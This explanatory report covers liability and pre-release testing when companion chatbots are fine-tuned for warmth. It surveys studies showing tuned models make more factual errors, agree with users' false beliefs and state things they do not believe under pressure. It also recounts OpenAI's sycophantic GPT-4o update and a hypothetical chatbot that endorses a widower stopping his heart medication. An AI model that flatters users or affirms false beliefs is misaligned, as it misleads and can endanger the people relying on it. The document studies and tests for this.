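# Who is responsible when fine-tuning a chatbot for friendliness makes it less honest

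## The three parties, the tuning and the legal terms

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to much as they would to a friend or partner. Each one runs on a large language model, which writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most app companies can't afford to train a capable model from scratch, so many of them adapt a base model, meaning a general language model that another company has trained.

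Companies often fine-tune chatbots to be friendlier. Replika and Character.ai, two companion services, design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy, and general-purpose developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also train for a warm manner. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that models trained to be warmer made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. When one of these wrong answers hurts someone, as many as three companies may have contributed to it, and courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility among them.

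### Who does what

The base-model provider trains the general model and offers it to others through a paid online service or as files to download. The fine-tuning customer chooses a small set of example conversations and has the base model trained further on them. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The app operator, which many statutes simply call the operator, offers the finished chatbot to the public, writes the terms of use, decides who may sign up and deals with the users. The fine-tuning customer is often the app operator too, but a studio can instead tune a model and license it for other companies' apps.

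*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a longer chain that includes cloud companies, data suppliers, model hubs and app stores, and in which one company can fill several roles. Its term "downstream developer" is broader than "fine-tuning customer" because it covers anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by changing the weights or by building software around it. There are many such developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

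How much each company can see and control depends on the arrangement between them. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads its examples and the training runs on the provider's computers, so the provider holds the file that shaped the model's new manner. The customer can't see every detail of the training. When Ibrahim and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o this way, they could scale the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), but OpenAI did not disclose the rate itself. The host can also be a different company from the one that trained the model. Microsoft, for example, has offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o on its own cloud, which adds a fourth company to the arrangement.

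OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, so disputes about them may well outlast the service. Google's hosted service continues, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives customers screen-by-screen instructions for using it.

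With open weights, the provider publishes the model files and anyone may download and alter them. Ibrahim and colleagues tuned four of their five models this way, on a single server with two or three graphics processors. The provider never sees the tuning examples and has no practical way to recall the model. It also can't rely on its safeguards surviving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a user of open weights can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that a customer who holds the weights may be better able to find and repair the faults it has introduced than one who works through a provider's interface.

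Sometimes one company trains the base model, tunes its personality and runs the app. OpenAI was in that position when it reversed a personality update to its chatbot over concerns about sycophancy, roughly the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user harmed by such a product still has to show that the company is liable, but the company has no upstream supplier or downstream customer to blame for the tuning.

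### Fine-tuning and system prompts

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the answers it ought to give. OpenAI and Google describe much the same procedure:

1. The customer collects or writes examples, each pairing a user's message with a model answer.
2. It uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. It can also set the number of epochs, which are complete passes through the examples.
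3. The training software compares what the model would have predicted with the answer in the example, then shifts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. It does this across the whole file, over and over.
4. The customer tries the new model on examples that it kept out of the training, and compares the results with the original's.

The file can be very small. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with fifty, while Google recommends at least 100 to 500. A tuning job may take minutes or hours. Google Cloud lists giving a chatbot a persona, role or character among the uses of the method, so a companion company that tunes for personality is using the service as its seller intended. OpenAI also tells customers to set up their tests before they invest in tuning, and a claimant's lawyer may one day cite that advice.

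Warmth tuning is fine-tuning that aims to make answers sound friendlier and more caring without changing their content. Ibrahim and colleagues built their training file from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with explicit instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy, and they checked a random 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. The customer supplies examples of a tone, and the software adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Nobody in this process asks for a less truthful model, but any other changes that come with the new tone also end up in the product.

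A company can also instruct a chatbot to be warm. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* defines a system prompt as instructions, written in ordinary language, that set an AI system's conduct and work behind the scenes of every response. An operator might write, "Be gentle and encouraging." This doesn't change the model's weights. In OpenAI's service, these instructions take priority over what the user types but apply only to the current request, so the app has to send them each time. An operator who regrets a sentence in its prompt can quickly delete it. A tendency in the weights is present in every copy of the model, including one used by a licensee who never saw the training file, and removing it requires training again or returning to the earlier model.

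Most companion apps could easily use both the studio's tuning and the operator's prompt to make the chatbot warmer. That complicates any later inquiry, because the warmth of a given answer may come from either or both.

### Accuracy, honesty and sycophancy

In everyday speech a chatbot that misleads people is dishonest. Researchers use narrower words, and the differences affect what the evidence can prove.

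Accuracy is how often a model's answers are true. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle because it never learned the right one is inaccurate but not dishonest.

A model is honest when it says what it internally represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a model a reason to say something false, then asking about the same fact neutrally several times. It treats a consistent answer to the neutral questions as the model's belief. Suppose a model writes in a press statement that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, but answers 11.4% when asked neutrally. Its belief is accurate, but Ren and colleagues count the press statement as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues also object that many tests developers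 present as honesty tests actually measure accuracy.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that he thinks it is London; a sycophantic model agrees. Definitions vary. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a false claim and exaggerated praise of the user as distinct behaviours. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes answers that contain no factual error but affirm the user where independent judgment called for a correction. Under that definition, politeness, warmth and suitable empathy are not sycophantic in themselves, so a companion app does nothing wrong merely by comforting a sad user.

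Most of the evidence on warmth tuning measures accuracy and sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, even on the questions borrowed from Ren and colleagues, and did not check them against what the model believed. A wrong answer may therefore come from missing knowledge or from a model that has the fact and states something else. However, they asked each question with and without a false belief attached, so the additional errors when the belief was attached come from answers that the user's opinion turned from right to wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter filter on ordinary models. It keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options change places, then counts how many of those answers a stated wrong opinion can overturn. Results of this type make it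 likely that some sycophantic answers are also dishonest in the strict sense, but it is still an inference that tuning for warmth makes a model less honest and not merely less accurate.

### The law in outline

The terms below come from the common law, chiefly as American courts apply it, and details differ from state to state.

A claimant in negligence must prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was damage, meaning a real loss measurable in money. Causation generally means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable kind of result.

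Product liability focuses on the condition of the product. A person injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without having had a contract with it. A design defect is a fault in the design, so every unit has it, and the claimant usually shows it by pointing to a safer design that would have worked. Failure to warn means that the seller did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, the base model may count as a component part, which is something supplied for use inside another maker's finished product. Fine-tuning may then count as a substantial modification, which is a change large enough to shift responsibility to whoever made the change.

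Misrepresentation is a false statement that another person reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Generally the claimant must also show fault, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true. A model is not a legal person, so the question is what a company knew and how careful it was. A company can know that its chatbot tends to flatter users, regardless of what the model itself represents as true. This is one reason the gap in the evidence on honesty may matter less to a court than to a researcher.

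An injured person brings all of these claims in court to recover money for their own loss. In a regulator's action, a public body such as the US Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general enforces a statute against a company, and it can often succeed without proving that the conduct injured any particular user. It may win a penalty or an order to change the product, but the injured user may receive none of the money. Companies can also agree in advance to an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's losses. An indemnity moves the cost from one company to another but does not normally take away the user's claim.

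### The case of the heart tablets

Suppose a small studio designs personalities for chatbots. It takes a base model from a large provider and uploads about 1,600 conversations in which it has rewritten the answers in a warmer style without changing the facts. The provider's computers run the fine-tuning. The studio licenses the resulting model to a separate company, which uses it in a companion app for the public.

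One of the app's users is an adult man whose wife has recently died. He takes tablets for a heart condition. He tells the chatbot that he feels low and that he is sure it would be safe to stop the tablets. The chatbot answers with sympathy and agrees with him. He stops taking the tablets, his condition worsens, and his medical bills and lost earnings come to $400,000.

Would the original model have corrected the man, and if so, how often? Would he have stopped the tablets whatever the chatbot said? Should the studio have tested for agreement with false medical beliefs before it licensed the model, and what test would have been sufficient? Can the studio defend itself by saying that it sold a tone of voice and that the operator chose to offer it to lonely people, or the operator by saying that it had no part in the training? The provider ran the job and held the file, but the file contained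 only kind and accurate answers, so what should the provider have noticed, and did it have any duty to look? Could a regulator act against any of the three even if the man cannot prove what caused his loss? If more than one is liable, how do they divide the $400,000, and can their contracts change the shares? Would any of these answers change if the studio had downloaded open weights, or if a single company had trained the model, tuned it and run the app?

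## Evidence that tuning for friendliness lowers accuracy

The main evidence that warmth tuning makes a chatbot less accurate is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Their tuned models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by about seven percentage points on average, and the difference grew when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. Other researchers have since argued that the fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop in accuracy and that the friendly tone contributed little.

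### How the experiment worked

Ibrahim and colleagues began with roughly 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users donated to a public collection. They sorted these into six types of request, including factual questions, creative writing and advice, and sampled equally from each so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task. They included refusals as one of the six types because training without them might have taught the models to stop refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in the resulting 1,617 conversations.

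The researchers tuned five models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and Llama-8b ("32b" means 32 billion weights). They checked that the tuning had worked with a score called SocioT Warmth, which uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate whether a passage is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". The more the estimate favors the friend, the higher the score. Human raters also found the tuned models warmer. The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training file and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

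Both versions answered questions from four existing tests. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams). For the fourth, which they call Disinfo, they used 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The models replied in free text, as a chatbot would, and the researchers reworded the medical exam cases as everyday questions about "my brother" or another relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgments.

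Each question came in 18 forms. The user either asked it plainly or added one of eight kinds of personal remark about an emotion, their relationship with the chatbot, or what was at stake. Each of these nine versions appeared with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London." The analysis covers 439,792 marked answers.

### The size of the error gap

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth tuning, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

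Ibrahim and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate the probability of a wrong answer while allowing for differences between models and tests. They estimated an average gap of 7.43 points. The coefficient on warmth tuning was 0.4266, which means that tuning multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. An original model's error rate of 20% would rise to about 28%. Averaged across the tests, the relative increase in errors was 60.3%, which is large partly because the original models made very few errors on some tests.

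The gap depended on what else the user said:

| What the user's message contained | Error gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

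These figures come from several regressions, and the one used for the last row gives a gap of 6.8 for the plain question, not 7.43. Sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect, since the gaps for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from the plain-question gap. The widower in the heart tablets case was sad and held a false belief about medicine, so the last row comes closest to his situation. But an average over thousands of questions can't by itself show what caused his loss.

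The article's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points, which press reports and legal filings are likely to repeat. None of the averages in the table exceeds 12.1. The main text does not explain which comparisons the range covers, but the averages pool five models and four tests, so particular combinations could have much larger gaps. The models clearly differed. In a chart that separates three of them by type of message, the scale runs to about 6 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Llama-70b and 25 for Qwen-32b. The range is therefore best read as describing the bad cases. A more typical figure is 7.43 points, or 12.1 for an emotional user who is also mistaken.

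### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors.

To check whether the tuning had made the models less capable in general, the researchers gave both versions of each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of ability may explain some of Llama-8b's errors, but it can't explain those of the other four models.

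Warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which suggests that the tuning did not weaken their safeguards. That result may not hold for every model. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tuned four small models on warm answers and found that some became easier to talk into harmful replies.

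The warm models gave shorter answers than the original models, but this explains little of their higher error rate. Their answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 percentage points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After controlling for length, they still found a gap of 6.99 points between the warm and original models.

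As the most important control, the researchers trained GPT-4o, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b to be cold, using the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. If the conversations or the training process had caused the errors, these models should have got worse too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

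The cold-tuning control has two weaknesses. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold answers may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth. A concise answer, for example, leaves less room for a comforting digression. The training procedures for GPT-4o also differed, because the cold version was less stable in training and needed a gentler procedure. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported cold tuning on only two models, but a third, added later, did not reverse the pattern.

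Finally, the researchers told three of the original models to be warm through a system prompt. Accuracy often fell again, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. These models had not been retrained, so training damage can't explain the drops. In the heart tablets case, a prompt from the operator asking for more warmth could therefore have added to whatever the studio's tuning had done.

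### A dispute over the cause

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the *Nature* experiment lacked an obvious control, a model tuned on the same conversations with the answers unchanged. They suspect that accuracy fell because of distribution shift. The training data consists of long chats on many subjects, while the tests use short factual questions, and a model that adapts to the chats may get worse at answering the questions whatever its tone.

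To test this, they assembled 15,870 conversations in much the same way and trained three models of about 8 billion weights each, once on the original answers and once on warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used.

| Model | Answers in the training file | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
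| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

Across these results, the simple average loss is 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones. Warm rewriting did not increase the loss overall, although Llama and Qwen each lost four more points on TriviaQA with the warm answers.

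This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, and in the *Nature* study only the smallest model showed signs of general damage. Shi and colleagues also posed TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, whereas the earlier study had the models write their own answers. Their sycophancy test used matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy, and the untuned models already sided with the user about 95% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. The critique therefore has little bearing on cases where a user states a false belief about a fact, which is where warmth seemed to do the most harm.

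Any explanation based on distribution shift must also account for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly did not get worse. Rewriting the answers in a cold style may have improved the training data. The models in the new control imitated ChatGPT's original answers, while the cold models imitated shorter, more direct ones, which may suit factual tests better. Comparing original, warm and cold answers side by side in large models would settle much of the disagreement.

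In the heart tablets case, the studio's tuning left the model less accurate than the one it started from, on either account. But if Shi and colleagues are right, the studio could have avoided most of the loss by choosing better conversations for the tuning, without making the chatbot any colder.

### Why a change of tone might affect the facts

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the trade-off. The first is that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language and evasion tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Training a model to be warmer may therefore also make it somewhat more evasive. The second involves an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer a kind answer to a correct one, the base model may already tend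 to favor kind answers before any customer tunes it.

Two other papers from 2026 examine that earlier stage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically that training on human ratings increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning with the data they use to teach preferences, measuring how closely each matched a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy. The two were about equally sycophantic per example, so a company that trains only on example answers may still teach a model to flatter.

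Researchers have known for some years that fine-tuning can have unintended effects. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that training on ordinary, harmless sets of instructions made models more willing to produce harmful content. In 2026 Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, led them to make illegal recommendations or express disturbing views on other subjects. The warmth experiment is closer to the 2023 finding because its training data contained nothing harmful. Given these results, a company tuning a model today would find it hard to argue that harmless training data can only have harmless effects.

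### Newer models and longer conversations

The *Nature* study has several limits when applied to current products. It tested models from 2024 and used a simple form of fine-tuning, while large developers may combine several methods. Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless expect many companion apps to keep using methods like theirs. If users seldom put a personal disclosure and a factual question in the same message, the study would overstate the risk. It could also understate the risk, because the training conversations were less intimate than those a companion company would probably choose. Each test consisted of a single message, whereas people talk to companion chatbots at length.

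In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations with eight much newer models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played a user who sent five messages, reacting to each reply and pressing for a particular answer. An automated judge scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the replies acknowledged what the user had shared. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a one-reply test would have missed nearly all of them.

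Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so those rates don't estimate how often the models flatter real users. They made two versions of each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed. If it failed both or neither, they picked one at random. They also didn't fine-tune any models, so their results can't show whether warmth tuning would make these newer models worse. The results do show that a customer's current base model may well give in under pressure before any tuning.

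Results on emotion are less consistent than the *Nature* study alone suggests. Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to factual questions and tested two small base models and tuned versions of them. Honesty scores rose in all six cases, and the models became slightly less likely to side with the user. But medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The untuned Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered a distressed user with details of crisis services and ignored the medical question. This counts as an error, but it is much safer than agreeing with a man who is thinking of stopping his heart tablets.

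The personality a prompt gives a chatbot also affects how sycophantic it is. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested whether they agreed with users' opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable the character, the more often the model agreed, with correlations of up to 0.87. But most models agreed less when playing a character than when they had none, so giving a chatbot a personality doesn't necessarily make it more sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an average sycophancy score of 0.05 across the characters and 0.36 without one.

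### What sycophantic advice does to people

All of these experiments measured what models write. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) also measured the effect on readers.

The researchers first gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because a ratio can't be calculated for one of the three sets of messages. That set came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

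Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users may therefore see its ratings improve as its advice gets worse.

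One of the experiments separated tone from content. About 800 participants read a reply that either took their side or didn't, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Taking their side changed what people thought, but the style made no significant difference. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would therefore be unlikely to help, and if warmth tuning harms users, it probably does so by changing what the chatbot tells them. The study is limited because it recorded only what people said they believed and intended just after reading or chatting, and it concerned quarrels rather than medical questions.

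### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues leave open the possibility of making a model warm without making it less accurate. They suggest rewarding both warmth and accuracy during training, or using examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Several groups have since tried similar methods.

Shi and colleagues built a smaller training file of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests, including mathematics, medicine and emotional support. In one version every answer was warm. In the other, which they call adaptive, answers were direct for mathematics and law, firm where the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. Training on the warm version lowered average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by only about half a point, compared with about six points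 for the large file of general chats. This suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but several of the examples came from the same collections as the test questions. A company that makes companion chatbots wouldn't have that advantage with its own users.

The same researchers also ran the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked neutrally. After warm tuning on the smaller file, the honesty score fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek, even though these models kept nearly all their accuracy. This is some of the most direct evidence that warmth tuning can reduce honesty in the strict sense.

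The evidence is still thin because the test has only 125 items and the results vary with the method. When Shi and colleagues tuned Qwen on the large file of general chats, its honesty score roughly doubled, with or without warm rewriting. The adaptive version of the smaller file led to higher honesty scores than the warm version in all three models, and Qwen's score rose by 20 points. But the adaptive version led to slightly worse results on medical knowledge, and Llama still agreed with the user on matters of opinion about 90% of the time.

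The heart tablets case also shows a gap in the adaptive method. Shi and colleagues assigned a tone to each source of examples as a whole, without looking at individual messages. A grieving man's question about his medicine calls for both sympathy about his wife and a firm correction about the tablets. Training data that puts grief in one group of examples and medicine in another doesn't teach a model how to combine the two in a single reply.

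Cheung and Yang instead rewrote the users' messages in the training conversations to be more sceptical and confrontational, and paired them with answers that stay warm while calming the conversation. Models trained this way remained warmer than the originals and resisted harmful requests better than models trained on ordinary warm answers. The method needs no extra safety labels, so a small studio could afford it. However, Cheung and Yang designed it to prevent harmful replies and did not test whether it stops a model from agreeing with false beliefs.

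A system prompt is the easiest option. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling the model to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. However, its rate of cold or dismissive replies rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, which a companion chatbot company would be unlikely to accept. A second prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced the sycophancy failure rate to 24.9% for Gemini and from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra, without making either model colder. The researchers had adjusted this prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also warn that there is not yet an established way to remove sycophancy during training, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

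## Testing a friendlier model before release

No established training method keeps a warmer model accurate, so a company has to measure how the tuning affected accuracy before releasing the model. The main test is to ask the original and tuned models the same few hundred questions, worded the way unhappy or mistaken users would word them, and count each model's wrong answers. Many companies rely on other tests, whose results can look good while the model gets worse, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

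### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, it explained that it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that the model had flattered people and had also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

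The update combined several changes to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to favor high-scoring ones. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others involved memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main score's influence, which until then had limited sycophancy.

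The new version of GPT-4o generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research hadn't become part of launch testing. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and user feedback and decided to launch, which it later said was the wrong call.

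Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would publish the known limitations of each update. GPT-4o's sycophancy has since figured in lawsuits against the company.

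The studio in the heart tablets case would tune its model on example answers rather than user ratings, so the model could go wrong for different reasons. But if the studio ran the same kinds of test, it could miss the problem in the same way.

### Why routine tests miss the problem

General-ability and refusal tests are a poor guide to whether a friendlier model has become less honest. The warm models in the *Nature* study mostly did as well on them as the originals, so a company that ran only those tests would have found almost nothing wrong.

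Ready-made test suites tend to have the same gap. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) presents a free toolkit for checking fine-tuned models. Its standard tests cover general ability, conversation quality and harmful requests, but not sycophancy or emotional users. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned models with the originals on 15 tests and 12,538 prompts, measuring compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, excessive refusal and general ability. A companion model could do well on all four measures and still agree with a user that he should stop taking his medication.

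Testing with neutrally worded questions shows only part of the loss in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much wider gap in errors between the friendlier model and the original when the user was both emotional and mistaken. User ratings can be misleading because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

### A before-and-after test

A careful company would take these steps:

1. Keep the original model, or at least a record of its exact version and its answers to the test questions.
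2. Screen the training examples for ones likely to teach flattery or agreement.
3. Put the same questions to both models and mark the answers in the same way.
4. Repeat the questions with emotion added, with a false belief added, and with both.
5. Compare the results with a release limit that the company set before it saw them.
6. Monitor the product after release and keep the earlier version ready.

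The *Nature* study is a good template for steps 3 and 4. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote five statements for each type of personal context, assigned them to questions at random, and gave every model the same pairings. They took the false beliefs from wrong answers already listed in the test sets. To check the automated marking, they had people mark 470 answers. They left refusals out of the error count, except on the conspiracy test, where they counted them as correct. A company that makes companion chatbots should write down, before testing, its own rule for counting replies such as "please ask your doctor".

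Tests should vary the emotional wording. Shi and colleagues used four emotions (sad, angry, happy and desperate) and placed each before or after the question. One of their tuned Llama models lost 5.3 points on medical reasoning when the emotion came after the question and 2.0 when it came before. Desperate messages lowered medical reasoning scores the most in two of their three Llama models. A test with a single sad sentence in a fixed place could therefore miss the worst cases.

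Public test sets cover medical exam questions and trivia, so the studio should also write tests for the harm its own product could do. In these tests, a bereaved user might say they are sure they can halve their insulin dose or stop taking a blood thinner. Some tests should run over several messages, because models often agree with a false claim only after the user persists.

The company should also test the model with the system prompt that the app will use. A better prompt alone cut sycophancy failures by about half or more in the four models where Pulipaka and colleagues tried it. A less careful prompt could presumably increase them. In the heart tablets case, the studio could learn little about the finished app from its test results unless it knew what the operator's prompt contained.

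It is also worth tuning a third model on the unchanged answers, a control that Shi and colleagues added. If that model gets worse too, the studio should choose different conversations. The control helps with repairing the friendlier model, but the release decision doesn't depend on it, because a model that has become worse is bad for users whatever the cause.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose the original model gets 12% of the questions wrong and warmth tuning raises this to 19.4%, close to the average gap in the *Nature* study. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. If each model answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per model is

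n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. With these figures,

n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1564) ÷ 0.00548 ≈ 375.

With only 100 questions per model, the chance of detecting the same rise would be about 30%. Detecting a rise half as large, from 12% to 15.7%, would take about 1,360 questions per model.

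Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because the company can compare only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the tuned model newly fails 10% of the questions and newly passes 2.6%, which gives the same net rise in errors of 7.4 points, about 180 questions would be enough. The usual method for such pairs is McNemar's test, which Ibrahim and colleagues used. The reduction depends on how often the models disagree, which the company won't know in advance, so 375 is a sensible number to plan for.

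That number applies to each form of the question the company wants to judge separately. Asking 375 questions in four forms (plain, emotional, mistaken, and both) takes 1,500 answers from each model, or 3,000 in all. A company that tests many forms should also correct for the number of comparisons, as the *Nature* researchers did, because about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance.

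A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suppose a test with 375 separate questions per model finds error rates of 12% before tuning and 14% after. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7, so a company whose limit is a 3-point rise hasn't shown that it meets the limit. If the tuning truly had no effect, the company would need about 1,840 questions per model for an 80% chance of showing that any rise is within the limit.

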